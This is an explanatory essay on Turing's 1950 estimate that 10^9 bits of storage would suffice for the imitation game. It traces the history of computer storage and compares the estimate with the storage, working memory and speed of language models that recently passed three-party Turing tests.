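# Turing's 1950 estimate that 10^9 bits of storage would be enough for the imitation game

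## What did Turing predict, and how did he arrive at 10^9 binary digits?

In the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, a person questions a machine and another person by typed text and has to say which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), one of the founders of computer science, proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. In the same paper he predicted when machines would play the game well and estimated that they would need about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) of memory.

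The prediction comes near the start of the paper's section 6. Turing believed that in about fifty years, or around 2000, people would be able to programme "computers, with a storage capacity of about 10^9", to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Some online copies lose the superscript and print the figure as 109.

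### The game and its pass mark

In the first version of Turing's game, all the players are people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and tries to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. The interrogator may ask about almost anything, from poetry to chess, but cannot see or hear the players or demand a practical demonstration. The machine may make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to pass for a person.

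Under Turing's 1950 threshold, a machine passes if interrogators are right no more than 70 per cent of the time, which means they take it for the human in at least 30 games out of 100. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), notes that some commentators reversed the figure and had Turing predicting that machines would fool interrogators 70 per cent of the time. Recent studies apply a stricter standard, the chance threshold, under which interrogators must do no better than the 50 per cent they would get by guessing. In three-party games, the win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human.

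The machines in those studies are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore hold a conversation. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Its precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter, commonly 16, 8 or 4. The number of parameters multiplied by the precision gives the model's storage in bits.

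### Storage capacity and the Manchester machine

A binary digit, or bit, is a unit of storage that holds one of two values, and eight bits make a byte. Turing defined storage capacity more generally, as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. His smallest example, a wheel that clicks round between three positions, has a capacity of log2 3, or about 1.6. An ordinary computer store of n bits can hold 2^n different patterns, so its capacity is n. Combining two machines adds their capacities, because machines with M and N states can be in M × N states between them, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

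To explain why the number of states gets so large, Turing imagined a clerk with 100 sheets of paper, 50 lines to a sheet and room for 30 decimal digits on a line. The clerk could fill that paper in 10^150,000 different ways, so it could hold the equivalent of about 500,000 binary digits. This was about three times the capacity of the computer at Manchester University, where Turing worked.

He gave the capacity of the Manchester machine twice, first as about 165,000 and then item by item:

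- 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 each, or 163,840
- eight electronic tubes of 1,280 each, or 10,240
- about 300 of miscellaneous storage

The total is 174,380 binary digits. The rounder figure is close to the capacity of the magnetic tracks alone, which may be where it came from. On either figure, 10^9 is about 6,000 times the capacity of the machine he was working on.

What Turing counted as storage matters when comparing a later computer with his prediction. In this sum, he added the tubes, which the machine could read quickly, to the slower magnetic tracks, which held 94 per cent of the total. He likened the store to both the paper on which a human clerk does his working and the clerk's book of rules, so the 10^9 digits have to cover the machine's programme, stored knowledge and working space.

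A factor of 6,000 probably seemed less daunting in 1950 than it sounds now. Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, listed the Manchester machine's storage as of that July at 1,100 binary digits. By the time he wrote the *Mind* paper, that storage had grown about 160-fold.

Turing cared about storage more than any other property of a computer because digital computers are universal: given enough storage and time, any one of them can imitate any other if someone supplies the right instructions. A computer that plays the game badly can therefore keep its design. At the end of section 5, Turing listed what it needs instead: adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate programme. He thought that people who complained of machines' lack of variety were really complaining about small stores. Even a small store, though, could make a machine hard to predict. He had put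 a programme on the Manchester machine that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn from its replies how to predict the next one.

### From the brain to 10^9

Turing argued for 10^9 in four sentences of section 7. He reported that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, but did not say whose estimates they were. He inclined to the lower values. He thought that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of this capacity, and that most of it is probably used to retain visual impressions. A game played by teleprinter makes little use of those. He therefore wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play required more than 10^9 binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man".

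The qualification about the blind man follows from the step about vision. If the machine's human rival is blind, the interrogator gains much less by asking how things look, and the machine can manage with little or no visual memory. Against a sighted rival it might need more, but Turing did not estimate how much.

Turing had held most of this argument since at least 1947. On 20 February of that year, he gave a lecture to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), the computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. The ACE would store about 200,000 binary digits, in 200 mercury tubes of 1,024 digits each, which Turing thought was probably comparable with the memory of a minnow. He estimated the human brain's memory at around 10^10 binary digits, the bottom of the range he gave in 1950. He already thought that most of this was used for visual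 impressions and in "other comparatively wasteful ways", and he hoped for real progress with a few million digits, especially in a limited field such as chess. In 1950 he added the imitation game and an estimate of the storage needed to play it.

It is less clear where the 10^10 came from. Turing may have been counting nerve cells at one binary digit each, as he did in the BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). He said there that the Manchester machine by then held half a million digits, which could be treated as equivalent to half a million nerve cells. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson put the number of cells in the brain at between 10 and 15 billion, but warned that nobody knew for certain.

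The conclusion depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's storage capacity one starts from. 10^9 is a tenth of the lowest estimate and a millionth of the highest. A tenth is a generous reading of "a very small fraction", so for someone who accepts 10^10 the figure has some slack in it, which fits Turing's statement that he would be surprised if more were needed. Someone who preferred 10^13 would have to believe that a ten-thousandth of the brain's capacity is enough for conversation. Turing offered no evidence to settle which of them is right.

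For comparison, Turing gave the capacity of the 11th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in a bracketed note as 2 × 10^9 binary digits, again without showing his working. If he allowed five binary digits per character, as teleprinters of the time did, this is 400 million characters, or about 67 million words at six characters per word, including the space. He did not say what the reader should conclude, but his allowance for the entire player, including its programme, is equal to half of that encyclopaedia stored letter by letter, which is more text than anyone knows by heart.

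Turing also thought that a capacity of 10^7 binary digits was "a very practicable possibility even by present techniques". That was about 60 times the capacity of the Manchester machine and a hundredth of his estimate of 10^9.

Turing thought machines probably did not need to get any faster. The parts of a machine of the time that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he expected this margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere. The game does not require quick answers either, and one of his sample answers is an addition that takes about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. He sounded less relaxed about speed on the radio two years later. Max Newman, a mathematician and his colleague at Manchester, objected that a routine that needs thousands of millions of years to choose a chess move does not solve anything, and that engineers were unlikely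 ever to make machines more than a thousand or two times faster. Turing replied that this was the one question involving "all the real technical difficulty", but took comfort from the fact that brains manage it in a reasonable time.

### Sixty programmers, or one child

Turing considered writing the programme the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and estimated that at that rate about sixty workers, working steadily through the fifty years, might finish it "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

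He did not print the multiplication, but it is easy to supply:

60 workers × 1,000 digits a day × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

This total is within ten per cent of his storage figure, assuming that he meant binary digits and that the sixty workers worked every day of the year. With 300 working days a year the total is 0.9 × 10^9; if he meant decimal digits, it is about 3.6 × 10^9 bits. The match is close enough that he almost certainly started from 10^9 and divided to get the number of workers. If so, the calculation gives 10^9 no independent support. It does show that he pictured the finished machine as a store full of programme, every digit of which somebody has to write. The calculation also takes the fifty years as given, and he does not derive them anywhere in the paper.

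Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed a child machine. Programmers would write a programme that simulates a child's mind, and teachers would then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the programmers would have to write only the mechanism, and teaching would fill the sheets. He guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so experimenters would try one after another and keep the changes that helped. He expected this process to work much like natural selection but faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

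Having a teacher rather than a programmer fill a child machine's storage does not change how much storage it needs. The storage may start out blank, but it must be large enough to hold everything the adult machine will use to play the imitation game.

Turing also argued that a teacher who can only reward and punish passes on no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. At one binary digit each, filling a store of 10^9 digits would take a thousand million of them. He remarked that a child who had to learn a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. So he wanted other channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. He had already taught one child machine "a few things", but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

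### What kind of claim is 10^9?

Someone who reads only section 6 could take the figure as a hardware forecast, that computers around the year 2000 would have about 10^9 binary digits of storage and that such machines would play the game. The grammar allows this reading because the phrase about storage is only loosely attached to the sentence. Copeland omits the phrase when quoting the prediction in *The Essential Turing*, and the rest still reads well.

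In Section 7, Turing gave 10^9 binary digits as an estimate of the storage "required for satisfactory playing of the imitation game". He based the figure on the brain and did not mention trends in computer memory. He dealt with the supply of storage separately and briefly, saying that engineering would have to advance and probably would advance enough. He was therefore making three claims: that the game requires about 10^9 binary digits or fewer, that engineers will be able to provide them, and that somebody will have written or taught a good enough programme in about fifty years. Any of these could be wrong even if the others were right. Computers might reach 10^9 early or late, whether or not that is enough for the game. A machine might also pass on schedule using a thousand times the storage.

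Turing offered little support for the first claim. He opened section 7 by admitting that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and he described two of his analogies, one with an atomic pile and one with the skins of an onion, as "recitations tending to produce belief". He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He was speaking of the whole prediction, but the storage figure is as weakly supported as any part of it. It rests on an unsourced estimate of the brain's storage capacity and a belief that only a small part of the brain does the thinking, so the exponent is best read as a rough estimate. Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* quotes the logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, who remembered him writing the paper quickly and with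 enjoyment, and thought he intended it as "propaganda" more than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy.

Turing did not hold firmly to the date either. During the 1952 discussion, Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the test if no questions were barred. "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," Turing answered, which means 2052 or later. He had changed the test by then. A jury that was not expert about machines would question human and machine contestants one at a time, and a machine would pass if it fooled "a considerable proportion" of the jury. He mentioned no five-minute limit. Copeland interprets the later prediction as referring to a more substantial success, in which jurors would be wrong as often as they would in the game between a man and a woman.

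That may be right, but Newman had asked only when a machine would stand "any chance", which is a low bar, and the 1950 game also put hardly any limit on the questions. Turing may have grown more cautious, or he may have been answering off the cuff. He gave no storage figure with the hundred-year estimate, but he still thought storage was important. When Jefferson doubted that it was just a question of size, Turing replied that size was what mattered in this case. If any machine could do a task, he said, then your first computer could do it too, "simply increased in its storage capacity".

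## When did ordinary computers reach 10^9 bits?

Large companies had 10^9 bits of storage by the mid-1960s, but personal computers did not have that much main memory until about 2000. Main memory is the fast electronic store that a processor works from directly. Disks are slower magnetic stores that hold far more for the same money. Most of the storage Turing counted in the Manchester machine was on a rotating magnetic drum, a forerunner of the disk, so counting as he did means including disks.

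### Disks

IBM shipped the first commercial hard disk drive, the Model 350, in June 1956. The drive's fifty disks held 5 million six-bit characters, or 3 × 10^7 bits, according to the Computer History Museum's *1956*. That was three times the capacity Turing had called practicable six years earlier. IBM leased the drive, which weighed more than a ton, for $750 a month. A customer who wanted 10^9 bits would have needed 34 of them, at $25,500 a month.

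IBM's next design, the 1301, reached customers in 1962. The Computer History Museum's *1961* gives its capacity as 28 million characters per module and says the airline reservation system SABRE used sixteen 1301 units. The museum's *SABRE, American Airlines' computerized reservation system* says American Airlines and IBM had the system working in 1964. If each unit held one module, the sixteen units stored 2.7 × 10^9 bits, at six bits a character. The total may be double that, because some 1301 units contained two modules, like the one described in *The IBM 1301 Disk Storage Unit* (da Cruz, 2001). Either way, SABRE had well over twice Turing's figure 36 years before his date.

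The IBM 2314 of 1966 was a single product that combined eight working drives and a spare. It held 233 million bytes, or 1.9 × 10^9 bits, nearly twice Turing's figure. The Computer History Museum's *1966* puts the 2314's price per megabyte at a quarter of the previous IBM model's.

How useful disks like these would have been for the imitation game depends on how the programme uses its store. According to the IT History Society, the IBM 1302 of 1963 held 117 million six-bit characters per module, or 7 × 10^8 bits, and took an average of 165 milliseconds to find a record. That allows about 1,800 look-ups in a five-minute game, which might be enough for a programme that consults a few dozen stored facts before each reply. Reading a whole module would take about eleven minutes, more than twice the length of the game. A language model normally uses most or all of its parameters to produce each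 word or part of a word, so it needs much faster storage than a 1960s disk.

### Main memory

Main memory took longer to reach 10^9 bits. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Gordon Bell and Jim Gray (1997) recall that a time-shared computer with eight megabytes of memory, about a sixteenth of Turing's figure, cost $1 million in 1975. Bell had been head of research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment.

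They also list the capacities of successive DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips, which most computers use for main memory. The first in their list, from 1972, held about a thousand bits, and capacity then quadrupled every three years, to about 64 million bits in 1996. Storing 10^9 bits would have taken about a million of these chips in 1972, 65,000 in 1978, 4,000 in 1984 and 16 in 1996.

Four thousand chips would not fit in a desktop computer, but a supercomputer had room for many more. In 1985 Cray Research introduced the Cray-2, which had 256 million 64-bit words of memory. That is 1.7 × 10^10 bits, or 17 times Turing's figure.

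Personal computers reached 10^9 bits at about the time Turing had predicted. Gray wrote in *What Next?* (June 1999) that the typical computer had "the requisite capacity". He did not say whether he meant main memory or disk, but by 2000 computers commonly had 128 megabytes of main memory, which is 1.07 × 10^9 bits. An undated University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What did Turing think?*, gives Turing's prediction as "computers available with 128Mbytes storage".

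| Year | Machine | Storage counted | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Manchester machine | drum and electronic tubes | 1.7 × 10^5 |
| 1956 | IBM 350 | disk | 3 × 10^7 |
| 1964 | SABRE, with sixteen IBM 1301 units | disk | at least 2.7 × 10^9 |
| 1966 | IBM 2314 | disk | 1.9 × 10^9 |
| 1985 | Cray-2 | main memory | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| about 2000 | personal computer with 128 megabytes | main memory | 1.07 × 10^9 |
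| 2026 | laptop with 16 gigabytes | main memory | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin, an AI accelerator with 288 gigabytes | memory attached to the processor | about 2 × 10^12 |

The disks in personal computers must have passed 10^9 bits well before 2000. Gray put the storage capacity of the human brain at no more than 10^14 bytes and that of a personal computer at 10,000 times less. That makes 10^10 bytes, or 8 × 10^10 bits, which is 80 times Turing's figure. A capacity that large can only be disk. If disk capacity had been growing by 60 per cent a year, the rate Bell and Gray give for storage, it would have passed 10^9 bits in about 1990. By 1999 a megabyte of disk cost about ten cents on Gray's figures, so Turing's 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, cost about $12.50.

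### How fast did storage have to grow?

Storage capacity could grow slowly and still meet Turing's date. To get from the Manchester machine's 165,000 bits to 10^9 in fifty years, it had to double 12.6 times, or about once every four years. From the 10^7 bits that he thought engineers could already manage, it had to double only 6.6 times, or once every seven and a half years.

The memory chips in Bell and Gray's list doubled in capacity every year and a half. If the Manchester machine's storage had grown at that pace from 1950, it would have reached 10^9 bits by 1969.

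Prices fell about as quickly. John McCallum, a retired professor of computer science, collected memory prices going back to 1957. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of a gigabyte in his data fell by about 36 per cent a year up to 2018, after adjusting for inflation, or by half every year and a half. A second series, from the market research group Objective Analysis, shows a fall of 33 per cent a year from 1991 to 2019, though it may draw on some of the same data. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) uses McCallum's figures, so it isn't an independent check. According to Stanford University's *Memory Prices*, McCallum's figures are also the lowest retail prices listed, so they are a better guide to what a careful buyer could get than to what the average machine contained. These limitations probably don't matter much, because the observed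 rate is more than twice the required one.

Turing's implied growth rate looks less conservative when compared with the history he could have known. Gray plotted the performance of computing machinery relative to its price since 1890, and found that it doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. He measured processing rather than storage. There is no sign that Turing projected the seven-year rate forward, but doing so from 10^7 bits in 1950 would have given about 1.4 × 10^9 bits for 2000.

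From 2010 onwards, McCallum's prices fell more slowly, by only 15 per cent a year. At that rate they halved roughly every four years, about the pace of improvement that Turing's prediction needed from the Manchester machine. Bell and Gray had repeated an industry forecast that ordinary computers would have 30 gigabytes of memory by 2010, but many laptops in 2026 still come with 16. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that memory prices had risen back to their 2007 level per unit, and linked the rise to the amount of memory that AI systems need. Even at 2007 prices, 10^9 bits cost much less than they did in 2000.

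### Gray's verdict in 1999

In *What Next?*, his Turing Award lecture, Gray checked Turing's predictions and called the technology forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic". That is fair for the main memory of personal computers. Turing was about ten years too cautious for personal computer disks, and about 36 years too cautious for the largest disk systems. He did not say which computers he meant, so none of these is obviously the right test, but he was too cautious by all three.

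In the same passage, Gray misquoted Turing's estimate of human memory as 10^12 to 10^15 bytes, when Turing wrote 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. The error raises the bottom of the range 800-fold and the top eightfold. The change at the bottom matters more because Turing leaned towards the lower values. His 10^9 bits is a tenth of his own lowest estimate, but only 1/8,000 of the lowest figure Gray gave.

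Gray added that the high end of the estimate still stood. This fits what Turing wrote better than it fits the misquotation, because Gray's own ceiling for the brain, 10^14 bytes, is 8 × 10^14 bits, just below Turing's upper limit of 10^15. If the brain holds anything like that much, Turing was wrong to prefer the lower values.

Gray thought Turing had been too optimistic about machine intelligence. Few people in 1999 called computers intelligent, and the conversation programs on the internet seemed to him a long way from passing Turing's test. He expected a machine to pass within fifty years, because computers were approaching the storage and processing power of simple brains, but he did not think hardware would be enough. He estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of about thirty of the brain's processing speed, and joked that they should start showing intelligence any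 day. Since they plainly were not about to, he concluded that researchers were missing something fundamental and that existing software was not on course to pass in the next decade.

### Conversation programs in 2000

At the start of 2000, the last year of Turing's fifty-year forecast, Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that try to pass as human in typed conversation. Judges talked for about 15 minutes with each of six programs and four people, and ranked all ten from most to least human. The college newspaper, The Dartmouth, reported in *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) that the judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen.

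Turing had predicted no more than 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes. The judges would have had to make more than three times as many mistakes for the programs to reach his threshold. Some of their mistakes may also have been about people, since at least one judge took three of the four human contestants for computers. The judges ranked ten contestants rather than choosing between two, so the percentages are not strictly comparable with Turing's, but the gap is too large for that to change the result.

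Alice, a program by Richard Wallace of San Francisco, won. James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who organised the contest, saw no dramatic improvement on earlier years. He said that programs often missed the point of a question, and he expected it to be "a long, long time" before one fooled somebody for five minutes. Asking what the letter M looks like upside down worked especially well against them. Most people can picture the letter and see a W. Turing had hoped that a machine could do without most of this kind of visual memory, at least against a blind rival. Storing the answer would have taken very little space, but somebody had to think of that question, and every other question like it, beforehand.

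So storage was not the only obstacle. If it had been, someone with a supercomputer could have built a good player in the 1980s, when the Cray-2 already had 17 times Turing's figure in main memory. The failure in 2000 is not evidence that 10^9 bits are too few, because nobody knew what to fill them with. This would not have surprised Turing, who had called the problem "mainly one of programming".

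Personal computers reached 10^9 bits of memory around 2000, which is also very weak evidence about whether the game needs that much. Memory was getting ten times cheaper about every five years. If Turing had written 10^8 or 10^10, ordinary computers would have reached his figure around 1995 or 2005, and people would probably still have admired the forecast.

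## How much storage do the models that passed the test use?

Meta's language model LLaMa-3.1-405B has passed the three-party game at the chance threshold. In the version that was probably tested, its parameters take up about 3.9 × 10^12 bits, or 3,900 times Turing's estimate. OpenAI's models have also passed, some with higher win rates, but OpenAI has not published their sizes.

### The three-party tests

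*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments on LLaMa-3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen released the first results in March 2025. They also tested two weaker systems for comparison: GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. Each person played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human player. Interrogators had five minutes to chat with the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen, in messages of up to 300 characters, and then had to pick the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

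A language model reads a prompt, which is a set of written instructions, before the conversation starts. In the basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and added background such as the rules of the game and recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Machine | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, online participants | Win rate, all games | Turing's 1950 threshold, all games | Chance threshold, all games |
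|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | met | met |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | met | met |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | met | missed |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | met | missed |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | missed | missed |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | missed | missed |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person nearly three times out of four, more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The evidence that LLaMa passed is weaker. Undergraduates picked it 45 per cent of the time, and Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the shortfall from 50 per cent was not statistically significant. But 108 games are too few to rule out a true rate of 40 per cent.

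Without a persona, both models met Turing's 1950 threshold of 30 per cent in the combined results but missed it by two wins each among undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates were harder to fool because they had more knowledge in common with the human players, such as current slang and the places to eat on campus. ELIZA also came within two wins of the threshold among the online participants, so it is not a very demanding standard.

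The persona, a few extra instructions, took up almost no storage but made a large difference. It raised LLaMa's win rate from 38 to 56 per cent and GPT-4.5's from 36 to 73 per cent, with no change to either model's parameters. In reply to the charge of trickery, Jones and Bergen argue that every machine needs instructions of some kind, and that a model could learn the same behaviour in training. Their results still fit Turing's view that programming would be the main problem, because both models had enough storage to pass but scored below chance without the persona.

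### Would interrogators do better with more time?

Earlier OpenAI models had already done well in a two-party test, where the interrogator talks to one player and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 77 per cent. The three-party game is probably harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

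In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) report a very different result for a three-party game with no time limit. They ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, seating the interrogator and the human player in separate rooms. Interrogators took 14 minutes on average, and only one misidentified the machine, so the machine's win rate was 3 per cent, far below both thresholds. In another 37 games, men pretended to be women, as in Turing's first version, and interrogators were right only 16 times.

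Temtsin and colleagues argue that time limits may explain why other researchers' machines passed. They point out that Turing never made five minutes a rule of the game. But his prediction did specify five minutes, so a five-minute game is a fair test of it. Longer games are a better test of whether people can tell the machine from a person.

Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time with a 15-minute version, in which 205 online participants played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent, so each met both thresholds. ELIZA won 17 per cent and met neither.

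Temtsin and colleagues reply that these margins are narrower than GPT-4.5's in the five-minute games, and that an even longer game might change the outcome. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 cannot settle this because they are different models. LLaMa played games of both lengths, and its win rate among online participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent in the longer ones. Temtsin and colleagues would expect a fall, but with about 150 games of each length, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in nine.

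The choice of model and prompt probably explains more of the disagreement. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and even GPT-4o did badly in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues also told their model to use formal language, almost the opposite of the slang that worked for Jones and Bergen. Temtsin's group found no significant link between game length and the interrogator's accuracy across their two kinds of game, although only one of the 22 mistakes in that analysis was about a machine.

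A Finnish experiment from May 2026 is further evidence that a machine can pass without a time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with relatively little text for models to learn from. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model met both thresholds. It had written its own persona prompt from the same description of the game that the human players received. People who judged by the style of the Finnish were wrong more often than right, partly because they took colloquial language as a sign of a human.

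The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant asked only about five questions on average, while also answering another person's questions. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations typically contained 22 messages. Nobody has yet published a test in which a recent model with a good persona is questioned continuously for an hour.

### From parameters to bits

LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so its size in bits depends on the precision:

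- at 16 bits per parameter, 405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits
- at 8 bits per parameter, 405 × 10^9 × 8 ≈ 3.2 × 10^12 bits

Jones and Bergen used the "Turbo" version of the model, which the cloud company Together AI runs for its customers. According to Together AI's *Llama 3.1* (2024), Turbo used 8-bit precision and followed Meta's method. That method stores most of the feed-forward parameters, which process each piece of text separately, at 8 bits and the rest of the model at 16. Given the dimensions in Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), about 80 per cent of the parameters are at 8 bits, and the total is about 3.9 × 10^12 bits, or 486 gigabytes. Together AI warned that it might change the precision later, so the experiments in early 2025 may have used a different one.

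Storing 486 gigabytes takes the main memory of about thirty laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Meta trained the model on Nvidia H100 processors, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and holding the parameters alone would take at least seven of them.

OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or ChatGPT 5.2, so any figure for their storage is an outside estimate. Their results therefore cannot show how much extra storage improves play in the imitation game.

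LLaMa's size is an upper limit on what the game requires, and probably a loose one. Meta chose 405 billion parameters to suit its training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, not with conversation in mind. Its experiments with smaller models suggested that about 402 billion parameters would make the best use of that budget. Mathematics and reasoning made up about 25 per cent of the training text, and computer code another 17 per cent.

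Interrogators had little use for most of this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Showing too much knowledge could even give the machine away. Interrogators who picked a player as human because the player did not know something were among the most accurate. Some of LLaMa's storage therefore held facts that had to be kept out of its answers for it to seem human.

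### Working memory

Turing's figure included working space, and a language model also needs some to keep track of the conversation. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMa's tokens average about four characters in English. For each token, every layer of the model calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant and combines their values. It stores both sets so that it does not have to recalculate them for every new token.

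LLaMa has 126 layers. Each has eight groups of keys and values, called key-value heads, with 128 keys and 128 values per token in each. At 16 bits per number, the working memory for one token is:

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 16 = 4,128,768 bits

Meta's paper gives the numbers of layers and heads, and the 128 is the model's width of 16,384 divided by its 128 attention heads. *LIMINAL* (2025), a paper on the speed of language models, lists the same dimensions. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the same total, 516,096 bytes per token, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

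At this rate, 10^9 bits hold about 240 tokens, or 160 words. The persona prompt is almost certainly longer than that, since it includes the persona, the rules, a description of the screen and recent news. Eight messages of 300 characters would add about 600 tokens, which take up 2.5 × 10^9 bits. LLaMa's working memory for a five-minute chat can therefore exceed Turing's 10^9 bits, although it takes up less than a thousandth as much storage as the model's parameters. For a text of 128,000 tokens, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a working memory of 66.1 gigabytes, about 530 times Turing's figure.

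Most of this working memory is there to save time. The same eight messages stored as plain text, at eight bits per character, take up less than 20,000 bits, and the model could recalculate the keys and values from them when needed. Engineers can also compress the keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 needs 70,272 bytes per token, about a seventh of LLaMa's requirement, so 10^9 bits would hold nearly 1,800 tokens. That is probably enough for a 15-minute conversation, not counting the prompt.

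### Speed

Turing thought that machines were probably already fast enough to play the game. For LLaMa, he was wrong about speed by a much larger factor than he was about storage. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 8 × 10^11 operations per token in total. DeepSeek's paper supports this figure. It reports that training LLaMa took 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token, and running a model usually takes about a third as many.

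At a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of the Manchester machine, processing a single token would take 26 years. A ten-word reply, or about 15 tokens, would take almost four centuries. To process 600 tokens of conversation within five minutes, a computer must perform about 1.6 × 10^12 operations a second, which is more than a billion times as fast. By comparison, LLaMa's parameters take up only 3,900 times as much storage as Turing estimated.

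LLaMa's size explains part of the gap in speed, but a much smaller model would not have closed it. At 8-bit precision, 10^9 bits hold 125 million parameters. A language model of that size needs about 2.5 × 10^8 operations per token, so the Manchester machine would have needed about three days per token. A game of 600 tokens would have lasted nearly five years, even if Turing's storage estimate had been right for language models.

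Turing's thousandfold margin came from comparing a single component with a single nerve cell. But by Jefferson's figure the brain has at least ten billion nerve cells, which can all work at the same time, whereas the Manchester machine carried out one instruction after another. If all the cells were active, the brain would have about a ten-million-fold advantage, even after allowing for its slower parts.

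A different kind of programme might need far less arithmetic. Turing had in mind one that people would write or teach, and it might have looked up most of its answers. Language models can also save arithmetic by using only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, many more than LLaMa, but it uses only 37 billion for each token and so needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as LLaMa.

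Speed was no longer an obstacle by the time LLaMa played the game. While Meta was training the model, each H100 processor carried out about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, enough to do the arithmetic for one token in two thousandths of a second. Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' messages according to their length so that replies would not arrive faster than a person could type them.

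## Could a machine with only 10^9 bits play the game well?

A machine with 10^9 bits could probably meet Turing's 1950 threshold, since a chatbot that was almost certainly smaller fooled a third of its judges in 2014. Nobody knows whether one could meet the chance threshold, because there appears to be no published test of a modern language model that small. LLaMa-3.1-405B's results don't resolve this, because its size is only an upper limit on what the game requires.

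The storage required also depends on the method. The most wasteful method is to store a reply to everything the interrogator could possibly say.

### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that replies by looking up stored conversations. Its programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each further question, it keeps only the conversations that still match. Block wanted to show that a machine could pass without being intelligent, since its programmers would have thought of every clever reply. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber points out in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence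 or Not?* (2006) that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection in 1956.

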